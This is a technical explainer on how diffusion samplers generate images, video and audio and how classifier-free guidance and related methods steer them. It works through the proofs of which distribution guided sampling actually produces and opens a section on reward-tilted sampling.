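# Steering diffusion image, video and audio models during sampling, for quality and for safety

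## How diffusion samplers turn noise into images and where guidance enters

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video or audio by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion all make images this way. A user normally supplies a text prompt, which influences every step, so different prompts produce different images from the same noise.

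Because an image takes many steps to form, software can push the process in a chosen direction along the way, without changing the network's parameters (its weights). Engineers call this guidance, and they introduced it to make images sharper and closer to what the user asked for, though it also makes them somewhat less varied. Guidance can also push away from something, so researchers have tried using it to prevent nudity, violence, skewed depictions of people and near-copies of training images. All of these uses start from the same few equations.

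### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The usual formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a method known as DDPM. They take a training image $x_0$, an array of pixel values between −1 and 1, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, which is a separate random draw from a bell curve for every pixel value. After $t$ rounds of noising the image has become

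$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 rounds. In their schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ ends at about 0.00004, so for practical purposes nothing of the picture remains.

Each training step picks an image, a random $t$ and some random noise, forms $x_t$, and feeds $x_t$ and $t$ to the network. The network's output, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, called the noise prediction, estimates the noise in $x_t$. The step then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between this estimate and the true noise. Ho and colleagues had derived a more principled loss, a bound on the likelihood of the data, but they dropped its weighting because the images came out better without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this lowered FID from 13.51 to 3.17. FID (Fréchet inception distance)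 measures the distance between generated and real images in the statistics of features computed by a standard image classifier, and lower is better. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used FID as their default metric but cautioned that no such metric is a perfect proxy for human judgement.

A noise prediction also contains an estimate of the finished picture. One subtracts the predicted noise and rescales:

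$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as mathematically equivalent, although Ho and colleagues got worse samples when they trained a network to predict the clean image directly. The best possible noise prediction is an average over all the noise that could have produced $x_t$. When $x_t$ is mostly noise, many different images could have produced it, and the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ is a blurry average of them. That is why a sampler takes many small steps instead of going straight to the estimate.

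Guidance rests on another way to read the same output. The score at noise level $t$ is the gradient of the log probability density, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$: the direction in which a small change to $x_t$ raises its probability fastest. Up to a scaling factor, the noise prediction is the score with its sign reversed:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

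Removing predicted noise therefore moves $x_t$ towards more probable images. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, one can sample images that are probable under the model and also satisfy some condition by adding the gradient of the condition's log-probability to the model's score.

### One denoising step

A denoising step takes $x_t$ and returns the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote it in a form that covers the two main samplers at once:

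$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image, puts back most of the predicted noise at the next, lower level, and adds a fresh random draw $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. DDPM uses a particular positive $\sigma_t$, so two runs from the same starting noise end in different images. DDIM, proposed by Song, Meng and Ermon, uses the same trained network but sets $\sigma_t$ to zero, so the starting noise completely determines the image.

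DDIM became popular for its speed. Generating 50,000 32-by-32-pixel images with a DDPM took about 20 hours on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, and the same number at 256 by 256 would have taken close to 1,000 hours. DDIM can skip most of the 1,000 noise levels and still produce good images, which made it 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that, with exact scores and infinitely small steps, a random process and a deterministic equation lead from noise to the same distribution of images. In practice, how closely they match depends on the number of steps. On one CIFAR-10 model, the random sampler had an FID of 3.24 with 1,000 steps and the deterministic sampler had 3.59. With 2,000 steps, their FIDs were nearly equal, at 3.24 and 3.23.

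Both samplers use the network only through $\epsilon_\theta$, so guidance can modify the noise prediction and leave the rest of the step unchanged.

### Latents, velocities, video and sound

Stable Diffusion and most current models denoise a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that represents the image. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses images into latents, and its decoder turns the denoised latent into pixels. The formulas above carry over with the latent in place of the image. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, also use flow matching. They mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and their networks predict the velocity along that line, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The sampler starts at $t=1$ and moves against the velocity in small steps. The velocity can replace the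 noise prediction, since $x_t - tv$ gives the clean image and $x_t + (1-t)v$ gives the noise. *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024) notes that one can sample an ordinary diffusion model with its deterministic equation in much the same way as a straight-line flow.

Video and audio models use the same sampling procedure as image models on different data. A video latent has an extra axis for time, and an audio model denoises a waveform or an image-like map of its frequencies. The *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes video models as using the same guidance calculation at each step as image models.

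### Classifier guidance

Suppose the user wants an image of class $y$, say a corgi. Bayes' rule states that $p(x_t|y) = p(x_t)\,p(y|x_t)/p(y)$. Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(y)$ does not depend on $x_t$ and drops out, which leaves

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the score on the right, and an image classifier can supply the gradient beside it. Dhariwal and Nichol trained such a classifier on noisy images, because it has to judge $x_t$ at every noise level, and used its gradient to change the noise prediction:

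$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

Here $s$ sets the strength. This version suits DDIM. A separate rule for the random sampler shifts the mean of each step by the classifier's gradient times the variance of the step. That rule assumes the classifier's log probability is close to linear over the width of one step, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

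Bayes' rule corresponds to $s=1$, which turned out to be too weak. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a diffusion model trained without class labels, the classifier gave the finished images around a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but they did not look like that class. At $s=10$ the probability rose to nearly 100% and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0. The images also became less varied, as recall, the share of real images that the generated set covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Using a scale above 1 amounts to replacing $p(y|x_t)$ with $p(y|x_t)^s$, which favours images about which the classifier is very confident.

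### Classifier-free guidance

The extra classifier has to be trained on noisy data, so a standard one can't be used. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) also raised the concern that classifier guidance might improve FID partly by fooling the classifier used to compute the metric. Moving an image along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a small change that fools a classifier without making the image any better, and FID relies on a classifier's features.

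Their way out was to turn Bayes' rule around. A diffusion model that can work with and without the condition already contains a classifier, because $p(y|x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t|y)/p(x_t)$. Write $\epsilon_c$ for the conditional prediction, the network's output with the prompt, and $\epsilon_u$ for the unconditional prediction, its output without one. The gradient of this implicit classifier is

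$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

Put this into the formula for classifier guidance, with $\epsilon_u$ as the starting prediction and $w$ as the strength. The square roots cancel and leave classifier-free guidance, or CFG:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

One network can produce both predictions if training sometimes hides the condition. Ho and Salimans hid it for 10%, 20% or 50% of the training examples and found that 10% and 20% worked about equally well, while 50% was worse throughout. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains that text-to-image models use an empty caption for the missing condition. The drawback is that every step needs two passes through the network. With 256 steps on ImageNet, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43, against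 2.97 for classifier guidance at about the same number of steps. With 128 steps, which equalizes the number of passes through the diffusion network, their best FID was 3.02. The method gets similar scores without a classifier gradient, which seems to largely resolve the worry about fooled classifiers, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed.

CFG still spread quickly. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it. Text prompts brought a second common metric, the CLIP score. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score measures how similar the two vectors are. A higher score means a better match.

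The derivation is loose. Trained networks give imperfect scores, and the difference between two of their outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Even with perfect scores, sampling with $w$ above 1 does not draw from the distribution the derivation suggests. Li, Wang and Qu (2025) add in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* that the guided path does not correspond to any known noising process.

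Papers define the guidance scale in two ways, which causes confusion. In the formula above, $w=0$ ignores the prompt, $w=1$ is the plain conditional model, and anything larger moves past the conditional prediction and away from the unconditional one. All scales from here on use this convention. Ho and Salimans instead write $(1+w)\epsilon_c - w\epsilon_u$, so their $w=0$ is the plain conditional model, and their best FID values, at 0.1 and 0.3, correspond to $w=1.1$ and $w=1.3$ here. Li and colleagues' scales are also one lower than ours. In theory, a classifier scale $s$ on top of an already conditional model matches $w=1+s$.

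### One step in numbers

In a toy example, an image has two values, currently $x_t = (0.8,\ 0.3)$, at a noise level where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$, and the next level has $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$. The network returns an unconditional prediction of (0.2, 0.1) and a conditional prediction of (0.4, 0.0), so the difference is (0.2, −0.1). At $w=7.5$, a common setting for early versions of Stable Diffusion, the sampler multiplies the difference by 7.5 to get (1.5, −0.75) and adds it to the unconditional prediction. The DDIM step then runs as usual with the result.

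| | $w=1$ | $w=7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction in use | (0.40, 0.00) | (1.70, −0.65) |
| Estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ | (0.80, 0.50) | (−0.93, 1.37) |
| Next image $x_{t-1}$ | (0.88, 0.40) | (0.27, 0.70) |

A gap of 0.2 between the two predictions has become a shift of 1.3 in the first value. The estimate of the clean image has also moved far, and its second value, 1.37, lies outside the −1 to 1 range of pixel data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, warn that estimates outside the range of the training data lower the fidelity of the image. The arithmetic is the same for a flow-matching model, with velocities in place of noise predictions.

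### Where a system can act

CFG works inside the denoising steps, but there are other places where a developer or a user can influence the result.

| Place | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The words that reach the model | A filter that refuses or rewrites a request |
| Text embedding | The vectors that a text encoder makes from the words | Removing the component that points towards an unsafe concept |
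| Starting noise | The random values before the first step | Another random seed, or a search over many |
| Each denoising step | The noise prediction, or $x_t$ itself | CFG, a negative prompt, safety guidance |
| Finished image | What the user receives | A safety checker, or a choice among several images |
| Weights | The network | Further training, or concept erasure, which edits the weights so that the model no longer produces a concept |

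The denoising steps give the finest control. At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski et al.) computes a third noise prediction from a list of unwanted concepts, such as violence and nudity, and steers away from it. It starts applying this safety term only after a warm-up period, because starting late changes the image's details but preserves its composition. A negative prompt is a simpler method that replaces CFG's empty prompt with the unwanted words.

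Stable Diffusion's own safety checker runs after sampling. It is a separate classifier that withholds a finished image if it seems inappropriate, but it cannot repair the image. Another option at that stage is to choose among finished images. The simplest method described in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is to generate several samples and keep the one with the highest reward, a number from a scoring model. This requires no further training but takes more computation per image, and it becomes very inefficient when high-scoring samples are rare.

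Of the methods in the table, only those that change the weights alter the model. The rest are code that runs around the network, and anyone who downloads the weights and runs them at home can choose which of that code to keep.

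## Proofs about the distribution that classifier-free guidance samples

Classifier-free guidance came out of Bayes' rule, and the same rule suggests which images it ought to produce. Write $c$ for the prompt or class, $p(x)$ for the density of all images and $p(x|c)$ for the density of images that fit $c$. Adding their scores with weights $1-w$ and $w$, as CFG does, corresponds to multiplying powers of the two densities, so the usual belief is that guided images follow

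$$\pi_w(x) \propto p(x|c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}$$

This is a tilted density, proportional to $p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^{w-1}$. If the model's implicit classifier assigns one image half the $p(c|x)$ of another, then at $w=3$ the first image's density relative to the second falls to a quarter of what it was under $p(x|c)$. The belief that CFG samples this density is still common. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026), for example, introduces CFG as aiming at tilted distributions, though it adds that the actual dynamics are more complicated.

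*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) disproved the belief with examples simple enough to solve by hand. In these examples, CFG samples a different distribution, which also depends on the sampler.

### Why the tilted density is the wrong answer

A diffusion sampler needs the score of the noised target at every noise level. To sample $\pi_w$, it would have to start from $\pi_w$, add noise, and use the score of the result. CFG instead takes the noised versions of $p(x|c)$ and $p(x)$ and tilts those. Let $N_t[\cdot]$ stand for adding noise up to level $t$. Then in general

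$$N_t[p(x|c)]^w\;N_t[p(x)]^{1-w} \;\neq\; N_t\!\left[p(x|c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}\right]$$

CFG uses the left side, but the target requires the right side. Adding noise blurs a density, and blurring it before raising it to a power gives a different result from blurring it afterwards. The two sides are equal only when no noise is left. CFG therefore uses the correct score only at the very end of sampling, which is why the guided path matches no known noising process.

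*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the tilt at each noise level, which it uses to describe the score, from the tilt of the clean data, which it uses as a reference for the output. In its toy experiment, CFG samples did not match the plain conditional distribution. Under strong guidance, the clusters of samples became too narrow, and some landed where the original data had almost no probability.

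### A Gaussian case worked in full

Bradley and Nakkiran's first example is one-dimensional. The unconditional density $p(x)$ and the conditional density $p(x|c)$ are both Gaussians with mean 0, with variances 2 and 1 respectively. The tilted density, proportional to $p(x|c)^w p(x)^{1-w}$, has variance $2/(w+1)$, which is 0.5 at $w=3$.

The algebra is easiest if noising only adds noise and does not shrink the image, so that $t$ is the variance of the added noise. The noised densities then have variances $2+t$ and $1+t$. The score of a zero-mean bell curve is $-x$ divided by its variance, so the guided score is

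$$\tilde s_t(x) = -x\left(\frac{w}{1+t}+\frac{1-w}{2+t}\right)$$

At $w=3$ and $t=1$, the CFG score is about $-0.83x$. The noised target has variance $0.5+1=1.5$, so its score is about $-0.67x$. CFG therefore pulls the sample towards the centre too strongly.

In the limit of small steps, DDIM follows the equation $dx/dt = -\tfrac12\tilde s_t(x)$, run from a large noise level $T$ down to 0. Substituting the guided score gives

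$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{w}{2(1+t)}+\frac{1-w}{2(2+t)}$$

Both sides integrate to logarithms, so $x_t$ stays proportional to $\sqrt{(1+t)^w(2+t)^{1-w}}$ along the whole path. Comparing the two ends of the path,

$$x_0 = x_T\,\sqrt{\frac{2^{1-w}}{(1+T)^w(2+T)^{1-w}}}$$

The exponents in the denominator add up to 1, so for large $T$ the denominator is close to $T$. This cancels the variance $T$ of the starting noise $x_T$, and the samples have variance $2^{1-w}$. At $w=3$ that is 0.25, half the variance of the tilted density.

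DDPM applies the score at full strength and adds fresh noise at each step. The pull shrinks the variance $V$ while the noise widens it, so $dV/dt = 2V\left(\frac{w}{1+t}+\frac{1-w}{2+t}\right)-1$. Solving this back from a large $T$ gives

$$V_0 = 2^{2-2w}\int_0^\infty \frac{(2+t)^{2w-2}}{(1+t)^{2w}}\,dt = \frac{2-2^{2-2w}}{2w-1}$$

The substitution $r=(2+t)/(1+t)$ turns the integral into that of $r^{2w-2}$ from 1 to 2. At $w=3$ the result is 0.3875.

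The same equations apply to a class centred at 1 instead of 0. The variances stay the same, but guidance now also moves the mean.

| | Variance, $w=1$ | Variance, $w=3$ | Variance, $w=7.5$ | Mean for a class centred at 1, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted density | 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 1.5 |
| CFG with DDPM | 1 | 0.3875 | 0.143 | 1.75 |
| CFG with DDIM | 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 2 |

Both samplers overshoot the tilted density in both respects, DDIM more than DDPM. For large $w$, the DDPM variance falls roughly as $1/w$ and is about half the variance of the tilted density, while the DDIM variance halves every time $w$ grows by 1. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but with CFG the distribution depends on the sampler.

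In Bradley and Nakkiran's second example, guidance changes more than the width of the distribution, so a different $w$ would not repair the mismatch. The data form two well-separated bell curves, one per class. Near one class, the other has almost no probability, so the classifier is already certain and the tilted density is almost identical to $p(x|c)$. Bradley and Nakkiran could not solve this case analytically, so they simulated it with exact scores. DDPM shifted the mean of the class, and DDIM shifted it and also produced a lopsided, non-Gaussian shape. At high noise the two classes overlap and guidance pushes the sample away from the other class, and part of that shift remains at the end of sampling.

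### CFG as a predictor-corrector method

Bradley and Nakkiran also describe what CFG does in terms of predictor-corrector samplers, which alternate two moves. The predictor takes a denoising step to the next noise level. The corrector stays at that level, moves the sample along the score and adds some fresh noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. Given enough repetitions, Langevin dynamics draws samples from the density whose score it follows.

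Write $s_c$ and $s_u$ for the conditional and unconditional scores. DDPM uses the score at twice the strength of DDIM, so one can split the guided score in a DDPM step into two halves:

$$w\,s_c+(1-w)\,s_u = \tfrac12 s_c + \tfrac12\big[(2w-1)\,s_c+(2-2w)\,s_u\big]$$

The first half is an ordinary, unguided DDIM step for the conditional model. The second half, together with the random noise of the DDPM step, is one Langevin step towards the noised densities tilted with power $2w-1$. At $w=7.5$ that power is 14. The sampler takes only one short Langevin step at each noise level, so the sample never converges to that very sharp density. The identity is exact in the limit of infinitely small steps.

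As a check, they ran Stable Diffusion XL with 200 guided DDPM steps, and then with 100 DDIM steps, each followed by one Langevin step. Judged by eye, the images looked similarly guided. Adding Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, while raising the guidance strength tended to improve the match with the prompt. With enough Langevin steps they sometimes got good images without guidance, which suggests that part of the benefit people credit to the tilt comes from correcting errors during sampling.

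The theorem covers only DDPM. Bradley and Nakkiran left open how to treat DDIM, which is more common in practice, and why the two samplers look alike on real models when they can differ so much in theory.

### The missing term, and two repairs

One can write down exactly what CFG leaves out. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean image times the probability of reaching $x_t$ from it equals the density at $x_t$ times the probability of that clean image given $x_t$. Apply this to both factors of the noised tilted density, and the score that a correct sampler would need turns out to be

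$$\nabla\log N_t[\pi_w](x_t) = w\,s_c+(1-w)\,s_u+(w-1)\,\nabla R_w\big(p(x_0|x_t,c)\,\|\,p(x_0|x_t)\big)$$

The first two terms are CFG. In the last term, $R_w$ is the Rényi divergence of order $w$, which here measures how much knowing the prompt changes the distribution of the clean image $x_0$ given the noisy $x_t$. Its gradient pushes the sample towards regions where the prompt changes this distribution more, and so away from the most typical examples of the class.

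In the Gaussian case at $w=3$, the missing term is an outward push of $\frac{3t}{(1+t)(2+t)(1+2t)}\,x$. It vanishes at $t=0$, peaks at about $0.2x$ near $t=0.5$, and fades at high noise, so most of CFG's error in this example comes from the middle of sampling.

Moufad, Janati and colleagues (2025) identified this term in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*. Because it is hard to compute for a real model, their sampler avoids the noise levels where it matters. The sampler first generates an image without guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises with CFG. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time given the others, and here the variables are the clean image and its noisy version.

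In the Gaussian case, if each round of such a cycle adds noise of variance 0.5 and removes it with guided DDIM at $w=3$, the variance of the samples settles at 0.43. This is much closer to the tilted value of 0.5 than the 0.25 of ordinary guided DDIM. With noise of variance 0.1 it settles at 0.48. The smaller amount of noise is more accurate but slower, because each round closes only about 17% of the remaining gap, against 54% for the larger amount. Every round also requires additional passes through the network. Running many samples in parallel and reweighting them as they denoise can also correct the error, but that method belongs with the theory of steering towards a reward.

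Xia and colleagues proposed rectified classifier-free guidance (ReCFG) in 2024 to correct the shift of the mean. In CFG, the weights on the conditional and unconditional predictions always add up to 1. They drop that requirement and choose the unconditional weight so that guidance no longer shifts the mean. The weights have a closed form and can be computed in advance from a dataset, so sampling takes hardly any longer. The Gaussian case suggests a drawback. For a class centred away from zero, exact scores keep the mean in place at every noise level only if the unconditional score has zero weight, which removes the contrast between the two predictions that CFG depends on.

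### An exact formula for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, go beyond special cases and derive the density that deterministic CFG samples for any smooth, positive pair of densities. In the notation used here it is

$$\hat p(x) \propto p(x|c)^w\,p(x)^{1-w}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 w(w-1)\int_0^T g^2(s)\,\big\|s_c(X_s)-s_u(X_s)\big\|^2\,ds\right)$$

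Here $X_s$ is the path along which the guided sampler arrives at $x$, and $g^2(s)$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. Strictly, the integral starts just above zero noise, because scores can blow up at zero. The first two factors are the tilted density. The exponent integrates the squared difference between the two scores along the path. When $w$ is above 1, the exponential factor lowers the probability of images whose paths ran through regions where the scores differ greatly.

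In the Gaussian case at $w=3$, the tilted density is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$, and the integral in the formula contributes another factor of $e^{-x^2}$. The product $e^{-2x^2}$ is a Gaussian with variance 0.25, which matches the DDIM result above.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The unconditional distribution gave every point the same probability, and the conditional one gave four neighbouring points double weight. A tilted density would keep those four points equally likely at any guidance strength. They drew 200,000 samples with 50 DDIM steps at each setting. At $w=3$ the rarest of the four points received 0.665 times as many samples as the most common. At $w=9$ it received only 0.099 times as many, and the two outer points had nearly disappeared from the samples. The formula predicted the shares of all ten points, misplacing only about 1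 to 2% of the probability.

The same paper uses the formula to design a guidance strength that varies over the steps, one of several practical fixes for oversaturated images and lost variety. But the formula assumes exact scores and does not cover DDPM. The path $X_s$ also depends on the guidance, so one cannot determine the shape of the output without following the paths.

### Does the error vanish in high dimensions?

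The examples so far have one or two dimensions, but an image latent has thousands. In *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026) argue that CFG behaves differently in high dimensions. They study two classes, each a round Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with exact scores and a stochastic sampler. The distance between the centres grows with $\sqrt d$ while the widths stay fixed. They prove that as $d$ grows, the distribution CFG samples approaches the conditional distribution at any guidance scale.

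The first version of their paper, *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025), has the plainest form of the argument. The unconditional score is an average of the scores of all classes, weighted by how likely each class is given the noisy image:

$$s_u(x_t)=\sum_k p(k|x_t)\,s_k(x_t)$$

Once the noisy image clearly belongs to class $c$, that class has a weight of nearly 1 in the unconditional score and the other classes have weights of nearly 0. The unconditional score is then almost equal to the conditional score, so their difference multiplied by any fixed $w$ is close to zero.

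Sampling therefore splits into two stages. In the first, the image's class is still undecided, and guidance pushes the image towards the right one. In the second, the class is fixed, guidance no longer has any effect, and the sampler fills in the detail. When $d$ is large, the switch between the stages comes very early in sampling. In Pavasovic and colleagues' set-up, noising multiplies the image by $e^{-t}$, and the distance from the origin to a class centre is $\sqrt d$, so the signal along that direction is as large as the noise when $t=\tfrac12\log d$. With 10,000 dimensions, the image at that time is scaled to 1% of its original size, so the class is settled while the latent still looks like pure noise.

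Pavasovic and colleagues show that in high dimensions the push in the first stage does not affect the final image, unlike in the second example of Bradley and Nakkiran. Towards the end of the first stage, the class attracts the sample so strongly that guided and unguided paths converge, leaving an overshoot of relative size $1/\sqrt d$. In their simulations with 5 dimensions, guidance pushed the mean too far and narrowed the distribution. With 200 dimensions, the samples followed the same distribution at $w=1$, $w=2.5$ and $w=21$.

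*Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools from statistical physics but reaches a different conclusion by letting the number of classes, $M$, grow with the dimension $d$. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with a random centre. If $M$ grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$, which includes the two-class case of Pavasovic and colleagues, the sampler settles the class early and has a long second stage in which to recover, so the distortion vanishes as $d$ grows. If $M$ grows exponentially, the classes separate too late for the sampler to recover fully, or never separate, and the overshoot and narrowing persist however large $d$ is.

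Ventura and colleagues also treat a continuous range of conditions, where the condition and the image are jointly Gaussian. Distortion then appears in every dimension. Bradley and Nakkiran's first example is the one-dimensional case, and putting its variances into the formula again gives 0.3875 at $w=3$.

| | Pavasovic and colleagues | Ventura and colleagues, separate classes | Ventura and colleagues, continuous conditions |
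|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two distant Gaussian clouds | $M$ Gaussian clouds with random centres | Condition and image jointly Gaussian |
| Number of classes | Fixed as $d$ grows | Can grow with $d$ | Infinite |
| Scores | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Sampler | Stochastic | Stochastic | Stochastic |
| Distortion for large $d$ | Vanishes | Vanishes unless $M$ is exponential in $d$ | Persists |

The theorems are consistent with each other, and the dispute is over which set-up resembles a text-to-image model. Ventura and colleagues argue that such a model has an enormous number of classes, because ImageNet has about a thousand concepts and a prompt can combine three to five of them, which gives at most about $10^{15}$ combinations. However, a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent has 16,384 values, and a number of classes exponential in 16,384 is far larger than $10^{15}$ unless the exponent is tiny (about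 0.002 per dimension). In their calculations, distortion is weak when the exponent is small. The argument works better if real images occupy far fewer dimensions than the latent has, which is plausible, but their theorem does not address that case.

Their other explanation, that the distortion comes from overlap between conditions, seems stronger. They say the number of classes matters because crowded classes overlap for longer. Prompts overlap heavily. A picture that fits "a brown dog on a beach" also fits "a dog on a beach", and adding dimensions does not separate the two prompts. For such prompts, the continuous case is probably the closer model.

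Practice also suggests that guidance changes the output distribution. People turn the guidance scale $w$ up to 7.5 because it visibly changes the images. Ventura and colleagues measured a shift in the average and a loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the scale rose. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why CFG works so well, and suspect that the imperfect scores of trained networks are responsible.

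The two-stage picture still holds despite the dispute, but sampling realistic data involves more than two stages. According to Pavasovic and colleagues, data with classes and subclasses have several such moments of commitment, one after another. Jin and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Ventura and colleagues, studied classes that consist of several clusters. They found that guidance first moves the sample towards the centre of the whole class, then suppresses the weaker clusters, and finally narrows the ones that remain. A guided model could therefore lose the rarer kinds of dog before it narrows the range of common ones.

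### Masked diffusion, where the tilt can be exact

Discrete diffusion models generate sequences of symbols, such as text or proteins. In masked models, noising replaces symbols with a mask, and sampling turns the masks back into symbols. CFG combines the conditional and unconditional rates at which a mask turns into each symbol. He, Rojas and Tao (2026) solved the guided process for sequences of one and two symbols, with exact rates and any finite mixture of classes, in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*.

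For one symbol, CFG samples exactly the tilted distribution. The noised state is either the original symbol or a mask, so there are no partly noised values at which noising then tilting could differ from tilting then noising. If a symbol belongs to class $c$ with probability one half, guidance at $w=3$ multiplies its weight by a quarter, which matches the tilted distribution. As $w$ grows, the probability of symbols that $c$ shares with other classes goes to zero, provided $c$ has some symbols of its own.

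With two symbols, CFG again fails to sample the tilted distribution. When one symbol is revealed and the other is still masked, the sampler needs the first symbol's probability under the tilted distribution, which is found by tilting the joint probabilities and then summing over the second symbol. CFG instead sums first and then tilts. He et al. write the resulting error as an explicit factor that depends on how the two quantities differ for each symbol. The guided samples still favour the parts of the class that no other class shares, especially sequences in which each symbol on its own points to the class. The failure therefore does not depend on Gaussian noise, and it appears as soon as an intermediate state reveals part of the data.

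### What the proofs can say about trained networks

A counterexample refutes the claim that CFG always samples the tilted density, but the proofs don't establish how large the error is in a particular image model. The theorems about CFG's output assume exact scores, and most of the explicit results also assume Gaussian clouds. A trained network's scores are approximate, its training images don't form Gaussian clouds, and nobody knows the true density of photographs that match a prompt.

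The proofs do give the likely direction of the error. In the Gaussian cases, guidance overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance when the conditions overlap or the dimension is low. This fits the stronger colours, more typical subjects and reduced variety that people see when they raise the scale. Only experiments can show how these effects grow with $w$ in a particular model.

Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two reasons why guidance might improve images. A perfect CFG sampler might produce a distribution that people prefer to the real one, for instance because the training data include many cluttered web images. Or guidance might reduce the damage from errors in the network. They illustrate the second reason with a small network trained on a conditional distribution with one dominant cluster and several weaker ones. The network's scores were accurate near the dominant cluster and poor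 elsewhere, so its unguided samples differed visibly from samples drawn with exact scores. With guidance at $w=3$, both sets of samples gathered around the dominant cluster, and the difference shrank. Guidance helps in this example by avoiding the regions where the network is wrong, a benefit that cannot appear in a theory that assumes exact scores.

According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), Chidambaram and colleagues showed in 2024 that with two classes in one dimension, stronger guidance drives samples to the edge of their class, and at a large enough guidance scale even a tiny score error can carry them far outside the data. *Angle Domain Guidance* argues that samples drift to the edge only in classes on the outside of the whole arrangement. Two classes on a line are both on the outside, but among many classes in many dimensions some lie in the interior, so the one-dimensional result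 may exaggerate the problem for them.

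## The theory of steering a sampler toward a reward

The tilted density that classifier-free guidance does not actually sample from is one case of a more general target. Instead of a class or a prompt, a developer can supply a reward $r(x_0)$ that scores the finished image $x_0$ on, for example, taste, prompt match or safety. The aim is to make high-scoring images more common while staying close to what the model would produce without the reward.

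### The reward-tilted distribution

Most of the theory works with a single target, the reward-tilted distribution

$$p_r(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x_0)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0)/\tau\big)$$

Here $p(x_0)$ is the model's own distribution, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower temperature gives the reward more influence. If $p$ is the conditional model, the reward is $\log p(c|x_0)$ and the temperature is $1/(w-1)$, the formula gives the tilted density that people expect CFG to sample from.

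Suppose 10% of a model's images have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. At $\tau=0.5$ the formula multiplies the weight of the good images by $e^2\approx7.4$, so their share rises to $0.74/(0.74+0.90)$, or about 45%. Their share is 23% at $\tau=1$ and more than 99.9% at $\tau=0.1$.

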